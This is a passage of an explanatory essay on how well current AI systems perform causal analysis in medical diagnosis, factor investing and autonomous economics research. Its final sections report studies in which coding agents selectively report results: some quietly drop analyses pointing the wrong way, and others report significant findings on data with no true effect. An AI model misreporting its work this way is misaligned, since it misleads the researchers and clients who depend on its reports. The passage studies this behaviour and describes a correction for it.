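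*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on emergency cases, using the records of real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. News reports often call it the o1-preview study because most of its experiments used that earlier model. The model and the physicians each listed possible diagnoses at three moments, using what the records contained at the time. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether the model or a physician had written them. When asked to guess the source, they answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time.

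| Percentage of patients with an exact or very close diagnosis | At triage | When the emergency physician saw them | At admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 66 | 70 | 80 |
| First physician | 54 | 61 | 76 |
| Second physician | 48 | 51 | 68 |

These figures cover 79 patients. The version in *Science* (2026) covers 76 and gives 67% for o1 at triage and 55% for the better physician. In both versions the gap at triage is nine patients, so its size is uncertain. The result is still impressive for a 2024 model working with untidy hospital notes. The model received only text, while a physician at the bedside also sees the patient.

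Brodeur and colleagues overstated their results in 2024 when they wrote that o1-preview had shown superhuman performance in every experiment. On five questions about the probability of disease before and after a test, the model did about as well as GPT-4. On six older diagnostic cases, its lead over physicians could have been due to chance. The paper's title in *Science*, as listed by M3 Global Research, no longer includes the word "superhuman".

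In eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, Brodeur said that a model might name the right disease but also suggest unnecessary tests that could harm the patient. Physicians judged o1-preview's plan for the next test in 132 published cases to be correct in 87.5%, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5%. Those patients all had a disease to find, so the results are little evidence of how often the model would suggest needless tests for people without one.

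Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September 2026 Darwin, a newer model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, got the first perfect score on MedQA, an easier test made up of medical exam questions. Exam questions are a poor guide to practice because, as Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health AI unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary."

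### What happens in clinics

A program that diagnoses recorded cases well may still not improve care, because physicians may ignore its advice or might have reached the same diagnosis a day later without it. In an earlier experiment whose results Brodeur and colleagues reused, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for physicians with ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians evidently made little use of the help available from it.

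Studies in working clinics have to separate effects on decisions from effects on patients. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to clinicians with or without a language model that checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When asked later, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so it had an interest in a good result.

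Evidence about patients is better for a much narrower program. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening or to screening in which software first rated the cancer risk of each mammogram. One radiologist instead of two then read the low-risk images. Cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This met the trial's aim of showing that the software did no worse, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. A program that can do only one thing took over part of a diagnostician's work, although spotting a tumor in an image is simpler than working out why someone is breathless.

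Conversational systems are at an earlier stage. DoNews describes a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which 98 patients discussed their symptoms by text with AMIE, a Google system, before seeing a physician. Another physician supervised every conversation live. A study of that size and design can show that the arrangement is workable, but not whether patients end up healthier.

### Diagnosis as a counterfactual question

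A patient's most likely disease is not always the one causing the symptoms. Jonathan Richens, who later proved the theorem about robust agents, studied this problem in 2020 with Ciarán Lee and Saurabh Johri at the British company Babylon Health. They gave the example of an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Many elderly smokers have emphysema, so a program that ranks diseases by probability may put it first, even though it explains these symptoms poorly. Angina, a shortage of blood to the heart, explains them much better.

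Their program asks a counterfactual question: how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if a given disease were absent? They call the answer *expected disablement*. For a disease D it is

E(D) = Σ_s′ n(s′) · P(s′ | evidence, do(D = absent)),

where s′ runs over the sets of symptoms the patient might have had without the disease, and n(s′) is the number of present symptoms that would be missing. To take invented numbers, suppose the smoker has emphysema with probability 70% and angina with probability 50%. If removing the emphysema would be expected to remove 0.1 of the three symptoms and removing the angina 1.2, the program ranks angina first.

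Computing expected disablement requires a structural causal model. Babylon's model had arrows from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms, along with assumptions about how several diseases combine to produce one symptom. On 1,671 written cases, ranking diseases by probability was right 72.5% of the time, and ranking them by expected disablement was right 77.3% of the time. Both rankings used the same medical knowledge, so the gain came from asking the counterfactual question. The 44 doctors in the comparison averaged 71.4%.

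Doctors wrote the cases and people built the network, so the study did not test whether a machine could do either task. But the program, which could only diagnose, reasoned at the highest of Pearl's three levels and outscored the average doctor in the study. Counterfactual diagnosis therefore does not require AGI if a suitable model of disease is available.

### What a treatment will do

Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview five written cases with questions about how to manage the patient. Its median score was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians with ordinary resources and 41% for physicians with GPT-4. The answer key was based on the agreed views of 25 experts, so a high score shows agreement with experts, who can be wrong about what a treatment does.

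In the 1990s many physicians prescribed hormone therapy after menopause partly to protect the heart, because women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomized trial, found more heart attacks among women who received combined hormones than among those who received a placebo. A model scored against expert opinion in 1995 would have been marked correct for recommending hormone therapy to protect the heart.

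One way to avoid such mistakes without running a new trial is *target trial emulation*, the method Hernán and colleagues teach, in which an observational study imitates a specified randomized trial. For the question of whether statins prevent strokes, the main parts are these:

| Part of the trial | How to copy it with medical records | A common error |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Select women who, on a given date, have had no stroke and no recent statin | Selecting on something that happened after that date |
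| Treatments | Compare starting a statin with not starting one | Including women who have taken one for years |
| Random assignment | Adjust for whatever led doctors to prescribe, such as high blood pressure | Missing a confounder, or adjusting for something the drug changed |
| Start of follow-up | Count from the date when a woman is eligible and starts the drug or doesn't | Starting the count before treatment begins |

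The last error can make a useless drug appear to save lives. Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital and 200 die within six months. Half of the 800 survivors then start a drug that does nothing, and 40 people in each half die during the next six months. An analyst who counts from the day patients left hospital will find that 40 of 400 treated patients died within a year, or 10%, compared with 240 of 600 untreated patients, or 40%. The comparison is unfair because patients had to survive the first six months to join the treated group. If the analyst counts from six months, when treatment began, the death rate is 10% in both groups.

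Including long-term users causes a related problem, because people whom the treatment harmed early on may no longer be among them. In 2008 a team led by Hernán reanalyzed a large observational study of hormone therapy as if it were a trial, following women from the time they started it. Clear protection against heart disease no longer appeared overall, and the estimate for the first two years pointed toward harm.

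Past trials can also provide a metric for observational causal analysis, which usually lacks one. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, researchers led by Shirley Wang used insurance records to emulate 32 randomized trials and compared the results in 2023. The correlation between the emulated and real effects was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records allowed them to copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Experienced specialists achieved these scores, so a fair test of an agent is whether it does about as well.

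An agent would probably find it much easier to check dates than to choose confounders. Software can check that eligibility, treatment and follow-up all begin on the same date, which would rule out the error with the useless drug. Choosing confounders requires knowing why doctors prescribe a treatment, and the records may not include the reasons. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about prescribing, but the older models tested on CauSciBench were weak at choosing control variables.

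Scoring an agent against past trials can also mislead, because the agent may remember the published result and, without intending to deceive anyone, choose whichever design reproduces it. Testers could use trials whose results have not yet been published, or alter the data, as Chou and colleagues did with the job-training experiment. A match with the trial still does not prove that the design is sound, because two errors can cancel out.

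### Limits that a more capable system would still face

RCT-DUPLICATE's weaker results came from trials that the available records could not closely imitate. If an insurance database contains no blood pressure readings and nothing that stands in for them, no analyst, however intelligent, can adjust for blood pressure. Better records or permission to run a trial would help. Even a perfect trial may be unable to answer questions about a single patient, as with the hospital's drug.

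Law and liability can also keep a capable program out of use. King and Nori wrote in 2025 that MAI-DxO was not approved for clinical use and would first need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review.

Other gaps may concern ability. They include false alarms in healthy people, needless tests, and signs that a physician notices at the bedside but never writes down. Microsoft's next study should address some of these gaps. Patients waiting in the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess will talk to MAI-DxO directly, and researchers will compare its assessment of who needs care first with clinicians' independent judgments.

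## Finance: explaining returns and market moves

Unlike medical researchers, analysts who want to know why some shares earn more than others can seldom run an experiment. They can't choose at random which companies take on debt, and they see each market's history only once. For most questions they have only records of what happened, though regulators occasionally provide an experiment. From 2005 to 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended some limits on short selling (betting that a price will fall) for the shares of about a thousand companies and kept the limits for others.

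The relationships in those records also change, partly because investors act on them. If enough people learn that small companies' shares tend to rise in January, they buy in December and the pattern fades.

An investor can make money without knowing why prices moved, so profit, a score that observational medicine lacks, is not a reliable measure of causal understanding. Anyone who picked large American technology companies in 2015 for reasons unrelated to their businesses did very well. A machine could therefore take over an investor's decisions without doing any causal analysis.

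### A better fit and the wrong sign

Many funds choose shares by factors that researchers have linked to higher returns, but most of these strategies have earned less than their designers expected. The usual explanation is that researchers tried many factors and published the ones that had worked by luck. *Causality and Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) argues that luck is only part of the problem. It uses the term "factor mirage" for a finding that passes the usual statistical tests but gets cause and effect wrong.

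A mirage can come from leaving out a confounder, such as a company's debt, which may influence both the company's price relative to its assets and its later returns. A mirage can also come from adjusting for a *collider*, a variable that both the factor and the return affect.

To see what a collider does, let X be a factor and Y the return over the following year. They are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so X is useless for picking shares. At the end of the year an analyst records C = X + Y + E, where E is independent noise with variance 1.

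A regression of Y on X alone correctly gives X a coefficient of 0 and explains none of the variance. Now suppose the analyst adds C. Subtracting X from C leaves Y + E, which is half return and half noise, so the best estimate of the return is half of that difference:

Y ≈ ½(C − X) = ½C − ½X.

X now has a coefficient of −0.5, and the regression explains half the variance in returns. Among companies with the same C, those with a high X tend to have had a low Y, because the two have to add up to about the same total.

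The error costs more when the factor works. If each unit of X really adds 0.2 to the return, and everything else stays the same, adding C reverses the sign:

| True effect of X | X alone: coefficient | X alone: variance explained | X and C: coefficient of X | X and C: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | −0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4% | −0.4 | 52% |

A fund that trusted the better-fitting model would sell the shares it ought to buy. It also couldn't earn the returns that the model seems to explain, because nobody knows C until the year is over. Enterprising Investor's *The Factor Mirage* (2025), a blog post adapted from the two researchers' work, gives a more realistic case. Two analysts estimate how much a company's quality adds to its returns. One controls for profitability, debt and size. The other also controls for return on equity, which, according to the post, depends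 on both profitability and the share's performance. The second model looks better on past data but performs worse when used to invest real money.

To look for colliders in practice, López de Prado and Zoonekynd ran the PC algorithm on the daily factor returns of 85 risk models from Barra, a supplier of factor data. In the model for Chile, growth has a coefficient of 0.082 when used to explain earnings yield (expected and past earnings relative to price). Adding earnings quality, a collider in the resulting graph, changes the coefficient to −0.028 and raises the variance explained from 10% to 23%. They list 26 such sign reversals.

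The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Each reversal appears twice with identical figures, once for the long-term version of a model and once for the short-term version, so there are only 13 distinct reversals. Some of the coefficients are tiny, including one that changes from 0.0003 to −0.0003. The regressions also explain one factor by another, so they don't show that any fund lost money. A variable counts as a collider here only because the PC algorithm put it downstream. The standard version of that algorithm assumes that no hidden variable affects two factors at once, which is a strong assumption for a stock market. If the algorithm got an arrow wrong, the "biased" coefficient may be the correct one.

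### How much of the remedy a program can carry out

*A Protocol for Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025) sets out seven steps for avoiding mirages. Software can do part of every step, but some steps also need judgment about how the market works.

| Step | What a program can do | What needs a judgment about mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Select variables | Find those associated with returns, without assuming a straight-line relationship | Whether a variable makes economic sense |
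| Draw the causal graph | Find graphs that fit the data, with PC or similar algorithms | Which of those graphs is right, and what nobody has measured |
| Choose the controls | Derive them from the graph with the do-calculus | None, if the graph is right |
| Estimate the effect | Compute it and test how accurately it predicts returns | How strong a missing confounder could plausibly be |
| Build the portfolio | Calculate weights, allowing for trading costs | Which risks to avoid because they have no causal link to the return |
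| Test on the past | Simulate many possible histories that respect the graph | Which changes in the market to simulate |
| Correct for repeated attempts | Raise the standard of proof as the number of attempts grows | None, but someone has to keep a record of every attempt |

Drawing the causal graph takes most of the judgment. Dates can supply part of the graph, since a program can reject any control that an analyst could not have known before the return period began. That rule would have rejected C. It doesn't help with the Barra factors, whose returns all arrive on the same day, and it doesn't find missing confounders.

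Language models may be able to supply some of the rest. In *FaVOR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, turn a person's market insight into an economic hypothesis. They split the hypothesis into conditions that should be visible in prices and trading volume, then write formulas to measure each condition. The software sorts shares into fifths by each formula and checks whether the condition gets stronger from the lowest fifth to the highest.

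In simulation, the resulting strategy beat an index of 500 Chinese shares by 22% in 2025 and the S&P 500 by 11%, after trading costs. FaVOR automates the translation of an economic idea into numbers, which used to take an expert, and its check makes a formula more likely to match its description. But Kim and colleagues never test whether the condition causes returns, so a formula could measure investor panic perfectly while its profits come from something else.

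### Objections to the factor mirage

*The quants who kicked the hornets' nest*, a trade-press article, describes the people who think factor investing rests on flawed science as a "small but influential cadre". Some of their critics doubt that there is any failure that needs explaining. In *The Reports of Factor Investing's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, Swedroe points out that every risky investment goes through long bad periods. The S&P 500 did worse than short-term government debt from 1929 to 1943. In *The Replication Crisis That Wasn't*, the investment firm AQR rejects the idea that the research fails to replicate. AQR sells factor strategies, so it has a stake in the answer.

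Others accept that factors have failed but can explain the failures without colliders. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) re-examined 108 factors for company bonds and found that, once the data were clean, most added nothing to the return of the bond market as a whole. One well-known pattern, in which last month's losing bonds recover, shrank from 0.99% a month to 0.09% because over 90% of it had come from a bias in how researchers measured returns. Other patterns came from filtering out extreme returns after the fact, which no investor could have done at the time. Colliders are so misleading in a backtest because they also use information from the future, but a researcher can fix errors like those in the bond data by cleaning the data, without a causal graph.

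López de Prado and Zoonekynd first made their case in a 2024 paper, where they derived the consequences of misspecified models by logic. LeCompte notes in *Inherent Misspecification of Factor Models?* that the paper had no empirical test. The derivation is sound, as the example with C shows, but we can't tell from it how many of the disappointing factors on the market are mirages.

Enterprising Investor's *Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026), a reply to the earlier post, objects on more practical grounds that a correlation is often the best guide available, because nobody can observe the mechanism or the market moves before anyone has worked it out. The reply also warns that a causal graph of a market may have to include the people using it. Rising prices attract buyers, whose buying raises prices further, and a fund that trades on a signal changes what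 the signal predicts. The graphs in the protocol have no loops, so they can represent this feedback only by treating each period's prices and beliefs as separate variables.

Lopez de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2025) go further in *Causal Factor Analysis is a Necessary Condition for Investment Efficiency*. They argue that nobody can build an efficient portfolio, one with the best possible return for its risk, from a model that gets the causes wrong. Even if they are right, a fund could do well on correlations alone, because a portfolio can be profitable without being efficient.

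One test of causal graphs in portfolio selection found no benefit. *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks* (Muthu, 2026) examined a standard method that divides money among shares according to how their prices move together. The study replaced the correlations in this method with causal graphs that an algorithm had learned from the same prices, and simulated monthly trading in 99 large American companies from 2007 to 2024. The main comparison used the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above a safe interest rate divided by how much that return varies. Using the graphs changed the ratio by between −0.017 and +0.013, a difference that chance could easily explain.

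Knowing the direction of the arrows seemed to help slightly, compared with knowing only which shares were linked. But Muthu got the same gain without any graph, by removing the movement that all shares have in common. He tested graphs that a program learned from prices alone, and used them to spread risk. He didn't test graphs based on economic knowledge, or whether colliders mislead investors. His result does suggest that letting a discovery algorithm draw the graph is not enough.

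### Asking language models what an event will do

*Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell investors what an event, such as a rise in interest rates, will move in the markets and through which channels. The 937 events came from *Guardian* news reports between 2018 and 2025 and were mostly political shocks, bank crises and economic policy decisions. For each event, a model read a short summary and data on 20 market indicators from the previous 63 trading days, including gold, oil, the dollar and the shares of energy companies. It then drew a causal graph from the event to the indicators, marked each arrow as a push up or down, and explained each one.

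Nobody knows the true graph for a real market event, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the graph was useful for forecasting. A separate language model forecast the next 7 or 15 days, once from the price history alone and once with the graph added. If the graph captured something real, the forecasts should have improved.

| Change when the forecaster also saw the graph (negative is better) | Error in forecasting each indicator | Mismatch with the overall pattern of daily returns |
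|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.0% | −2.4% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.9% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.3% | +0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.9% | +3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.7% | +6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.5% | +3.7% |

No model's graphs reduced both the forecasting error and the mismatch. To check whether the forecaster could use a graph at all, the researchers also gave it graphs built by a statistical program from data on how markets had reacted. No one could have drawn these graphs in advance, but they cut the error by 14% and the mismatch by 5%, so the forecaster can evidently use a good graph.

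The comparison with human analysts is much smaller and concerns gold. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, drew an arrow from the event to a higher gold price for 87 different events, each time with the explanation "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand". Zheng and colleagues checked three of these against what professional analysts wrote at the time:

- On March 12, 2020, as shares had their worst day since 1987, investors were selling gold too, because they needed cash to cover their losses elsewhere.
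- On February 15, 2022, Russia announced a partial withdrawal of troops from the Ukrainian border. An analyst attributed weaker demand for gold to the easing of tension.
- On March 21, 2023, the US Treasury secretary promised to protect depositors at smaller banks, which helped restore confidence and so gave people less reason to seek safety.

The model had learned a true generalization but applied it to a case where something else was happening. It also wrote that the dollar would strengthen, then marked the arrow as a fall. But these errors come from one weak model, which repeated an earlier explanation word for word on 58% of its arrows from events to indicators. GPT-5 did so on 12.5%, and Gemini almost never did.

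The scores in the table are more troubling because the models could have read about the aftermath of most of the events in training. Still, a correct graph might not improve a forecast. If gold jumps within minutes of the news, an arrow from the news to gold is correct but of little use for predicting how gold will move the following week. The graphs also gave only the directions of effects, not their sizes. GPT-5 and Gemini ran with little time to reason, and the study includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

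### Profits and explanations that don't match

*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) scores models on both their profits and their reasoning. Its benchmark draws on about 201,000 decisions by 151 investors, many of them YouTube commentators. A model receives an investor's profile and the current news, and must produce an argument and a trade. A language model grades the argument on whether it reflects the news and makes sense.

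| | Fits the news (out of 5) | Makes sense (out of 5) | Profitable trades | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 72% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 4.2 | 51% | 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 46% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.8 | 4.1 | 40% | 3.8% |

All four models wrote plausible arguments, and the grader gave them nearly equal scores for plausibility. They differed in how much their arguments had to do with events. Qwen3-Max scored worst on this second measure but had the second-best return.

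Jiang and colleagues list overall scores for four models, which imply outcome scores between about 0.2 and 4.4 out of 5. Under their formula, none of the four can have matched the experts' profits. Yet they write that four of five models beat the experts' profits and earned perfect outcome scores.

A worked case from October 2025 shows how loosely a model's profit can be connected to its explanation. The models were given the profile of Cathie Wood, an American fund manager known for technology shares. Qwen3-Max noted that a canal in southern China was 65% complete, bought a Chinese stock and made 11%, the best return. Wood's own recorded trade, in gold and government bonds, made 3.5%. Claude and GPT-5 both bought the Japanese share index for much the same reason, and for these trades the paper reports a gain of 0.7% after two weeks and a loss of 15.7% after one week. Both figures can be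 right only if the index lost about a sixth of its value in one week and regained it in the next, so at least one is probably wrong.

Jiang and colleagues also let models trade American shares with simulated money for seven weeks from November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.3%. GPT-5 and Claude score higher than DeepSeek-V3 on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Seven weeks of one rising market can't establish the team's conclusions that those abilities don't carry over to investing and that GPT-5 and Claude merely repeated what the market already believed.

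### What a record of returns can prove

The length of the record needed to rule out luck depends on a strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio. If the ratio is S, the usual test statistic after T years is about S × √T, and researchers normally want it to be at least 2. A strategy with a ratio of 1, which is very good, needs four years, and one with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16. To pass after seven weeks, a strategy would need a ratio of about 5.5, or more if it was the best of several that someone tried. An index of classic factor strategies cited in Enterprising Investor has had a ratio of 0.17 since 2007. At that rate it would take well over a century to tell whether those strategies earn anything at all, which is one reason the argument about their failure is so hard to settle.

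Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge funds, has a longer record of using such systems with real money. In July 2024 it started a $2 billion fund that relies on machine learning for its decisions and was to include models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (2024). Bridgewater describes the system behind the fund as a "Reasoning Engine" that combines language models with statistical models and reasoning tools. According to GMT8 Press, chief executive Nir Bar Dea said a year later that the fund had performed comparably to strategies run by people, but he didn't disclose its return.

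If Bar Dea is right, a system well short of AGI can make investment decisions about as profitably as some of the world's best-paid professionals. It is unclear how much of this is the system's own work, because people at Bridgewater had already worked out many of the mechanisms. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* explains that the system was given fifty years of the firm's research, including a written record of its investors' reasoning, and that feedback from those investors improves it.

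Bridgewater's flagship fund, Pure Alpha, gained 18.4% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater’s Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (2026). Insights from AIA Labs flow into Pure Alpha, so AI may have contributed. But Bridgewater set up AIA Labs in 2023, the same year that Bar Dea led a major restructuring, as Institutional Investor's *Behind Bridgewater's Surge* recounts. Markets also changed, so attributing the gain to AI would require its own causal analysis, based on one company with one history and no control group.

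Live returns have two advantages over simulations. The prices can't have been in the model's training data, and the results include actual trading costs. A long enough record can show that a strategy makes money, but it can't show whether the reasons behind it were right, because two funds that held the same shares for opposite reasons would have identical returns. A poor return doesn't prove that an explanation was wrong either, because a correct explanation that everyone already knows is reflected in the price and earns nothing extra.

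An explanation becomes testable when it predicts something besides profit. Suppose a system attributes its gains to buying from indebted investors who are forced to sell. If it is right, those gains should shrink when borrowing is easy, and the system can make that prediction in advance. The experiment with short selling offered an even better test, because an analyst could have predicted how the two groups of shares would differ before anyone knew the results.

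## Research: studies carried out by autonomous systems

Academic research aims to produce a correct explanation, whereas a fund can profit without one. Researchers publish their data and methods with the explanation so that others can check it. In 2026, AI systems began to carry out whole studies on a large scale, from choosing the question to writing the paper. There is much more evidence that these systems can finish a study than that they can finish one people have good reason to believe.

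### A thousand policy papers

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) is an experiment by the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. Its purpose is to find out whether agents can estimate the effects of public policies without human help. According to a summary of Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, a paper goes through these stages:

1. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes policy questions, and models from other companies rank them.
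2. The agent downloads real data from public sources. If the data don't exist, it moves on to another question.
3. It writes and runs the statistical code, estimates the effect and drafts the paper.
4. Other models review the design, theory, figures and prose, and the agent revises the paper.
5. Software scans the code for made-up data and reruns the analysis. A paper that fails these checks starts the tournament with extra losses.
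6. In the tournament, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares papers two at a time, including papers from leading economics journals, and picks the better one.

The system had produced 1,000 papers by April 13, 2026. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, analyzed the 981 that had played at least one match, along with 41 by human economists. The AI papers had an average Elo rating (a scale borrowed from chess) of 1263, and the human papers averaged 1743. On the usual Elo scale, a paper with the lower rating would beat one with the higher rating with probability

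1 / (1 + 10^((1743 − 1263)/400)) ≈ 6%.

*Scott's Mixtape*, Personal Learnings' digest of the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter, gives similar figures from early March, when AI papers won between 4.7% and 7.6% of such matches.

The tournament shows that APE's papers fall well short of the best published work, but it doesn't compare them with ordinary professional work. Leading journals reject most submissions, so the average economist's draft might also lose to the papers they publish. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have overtaken. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work. Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet that definition, so producing a complete causal study does not require AGI in that sense.

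It is harder to establish whether the studies are right. Hernán and colleagues argued that observational research has no metric for scoring an answer. The tournament supplies one, but it measures how well a paper persuades a language model. The judge is instructed to reward credible designs, even when they find no effect, and to penalize failed checks. It can notice that a paper never examined the trends before a policy began. But it can't discover that the same states also changed their taxes that year if the paper doesn't mention it, so a confounder nobody has thought of doesn't count against a paper.

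### Familiar topics and familiar designs

Zampa used the tournament scores to ask whether agents do better on topics that economists have already studied heavily. A program converted 1.67 million economics abstracts, and those of the APE papers, into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are alike. For each paper, Zampa took the 100 most similar abstracts and computed

S = (1/100) Σⱼ exp((sⱼ − 1)/τ),

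where sⱼ is the similarity of abstract *j* (1 means identical) and τ controls how quickly less similar abstracts stop counting. With τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.37 to the sum and one with a similarity of 0.7 adds only 0.05. A high S means that the paper is in a crowded part of the literature.

AI papers with a high S scored better in the tournament, while human papers showed no such pattern. The judge may prefer familiar topics, but Zampa thinks it more likely that the agents do better work on them, because a judge with that preference should also have favored human papers on familiar topics. The sample of 41 human papers is too small to rule out such a preference, and Zampa calls the interpretation suggestive. The availability of data could also explain the pattern. Economists concentrate on topics with good public data, and an agent that can only download public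 files needs such data to write a good paper.

If Zampa is right, the weakness matters more for discovery than for routine professional work. For example, a labor ministry that wants to know how its minimum wage affected employment can draw on an enormous literature.

The agents also use familiar designs. Of 592 APE papers that Goldsmith-Pinkham examined in *AI One-Shot Papers* (2026), 64.2% were self-described difference-in-differences or event studies, which follow an outcome before and after a known date. Nearly 74% mentioned difference-in-differences at least three times, compared with about 35% of National Bureau of Economic Research working papers in similar fields. Goldsmith-Pinkham worries that difference-in-differences is the easiest design to run by formula but takes a lot of judgment to do well, for instance about whether the parallel-trends assumption is plausible.

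The agents choose their own questions, and public data on states that changed a law in different years suit difference-in-differences well, so the design's high share doesn't show that the agents use it badly. Cunningham's experiments are better evidence of a problem. He had 15 separate agents apply the design to the same Brazilian data, three in each of five statistical packages. They agreed on the comparison group and the other main features of the design but chose different control variables, and one estimate was about 11 times another.

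The 15 estimates had a standard deviation of 0.442, while the standard errors in the agents' reports, which are meant to measure uncertainty, averaged 0.185. Anyone who read only one report would have been far too confident in its estimate. But about 77% of the variation came from the choice of package, so much of the problem may lie in how the packages handle control variables.

### Choosing the result that looks best

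Someone who runs several agents can at least see when they disagree. It is harder to detect when an agent tries many analyses and reports only the most impressive result. Researchers usually judge results by the *p-value*, the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the true effect is zero, and call a result significant if p is below 0.05. An agent that tries 20 analyses of pure noise will probably find at least one significant result.

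In March 2026 Cunningham looked for signs of this in the 651 papers APE had produced by then. He sent every paper to OpenAI's models for analysis, according to his post, the opening of which appears in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. He found a suspicious number of results right at the threshold for significance and concluded that the agents were reporting selectively.

Three days later he withdrew the claim, as Personal Learnings recounts. A result is significant when the estimate is about twice its standard error, and Cunningham had calculated that ratio from rounded figures. If a paper gives an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio appears to be 2, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 (0.015 divided by 0.015) to 5 (0.025 divided by 0.005). When he left out the ratios of exactly 2, his measure of the pile-up fell from 1.52 to 1.02, which means almost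 no pile-up.

The 651 papers therefore provide no evidence of selective reporting, but they don't rule it out, because a finished paper seldom lists the analyses its author abandoned. Claude Code logs them, and Cunningham read such logs in another experiment, in which 300 agents estimated how minimum wages affect employment. Agents he had nudged to expect job losses switched to methods and time periods that gave more negative estimates. They also quietly dropped analyses that pointed the other way.

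In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) ran a cleaner test, using data in which the treatments had no effect. The data came from three published experiments, on a workplace wellness program, on giving mothers financial information, and on ethical shopping. In the first two, they shuffled the column showing who had received the treatment. In the third, they added a column for a random treatment that nobody had received. They disguised the studies, made 34 versions of each, and asked GPT-6 Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" that could motivate a team's next study. With no true effects, a sound test should have come out significant about 5% of the time.

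| Experiment, with no true effect | Agent's result was significant | Still significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness program | 100% | 8.8% |
| Financial information | 97.1% | 0% |
| Ethical shopping | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| All 102 data sets | 97.1% | 5.9% |

Other models did this too. On simulated data about a job program that had no effect, Luna reported a significant result 98% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%. The data contained nine outcomes, each measured twice. An analyst who picked the best of 18 independent tests would get a significant result about 60% of the time, because 1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.60. The agents could also choose among subgroups and control variables.

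Luna's statistical code was correct. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same programs on fresh simulated data, the programs gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The error came from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. A request for a compelling finding encourages this, and a human analyst might have responded the same way, but many clients make such requests. The instructions also required the agent to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

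Newer models may be less prone to some kinds of bias. When Gunsilius and colleagues told copies of the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold anti-immigration views, 13 of 18 found that immigration significantly reduced public support for welfare, while 9 of 19 copies told to hold pro-immigration views found a significant increase. No copy of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned views. Cunningham's nudged agents date from April 2026 at the latest, so newer agents may be harder to push in a chosen direction, but they still pick results that look strong.

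### Replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can do the same job again with no memory of the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues base their correction on this:

1. Keep the code for the analysis that the agent reported.
2. Run it on many random subsets of the data. Separate the subsets in which its p-value is at least as small as the reported one from those in which it is larger.
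3. Give subsets of each kind to fresh copies of the agent, with the original instructions, and count how often they choose the same analysis.

If the copies choose it equally often in both groups, the result did not influence the choice and the p-value can stand. Otherwise, let *p* be the reported p-value, *a*₁ the share of copies that choose the analysis when it looks good, and *a*₀ the share that choose it when it doesn't. The corrected p-value is

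p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an analysis of a nonexistent effect looks this good, given that the agent chose to report it.

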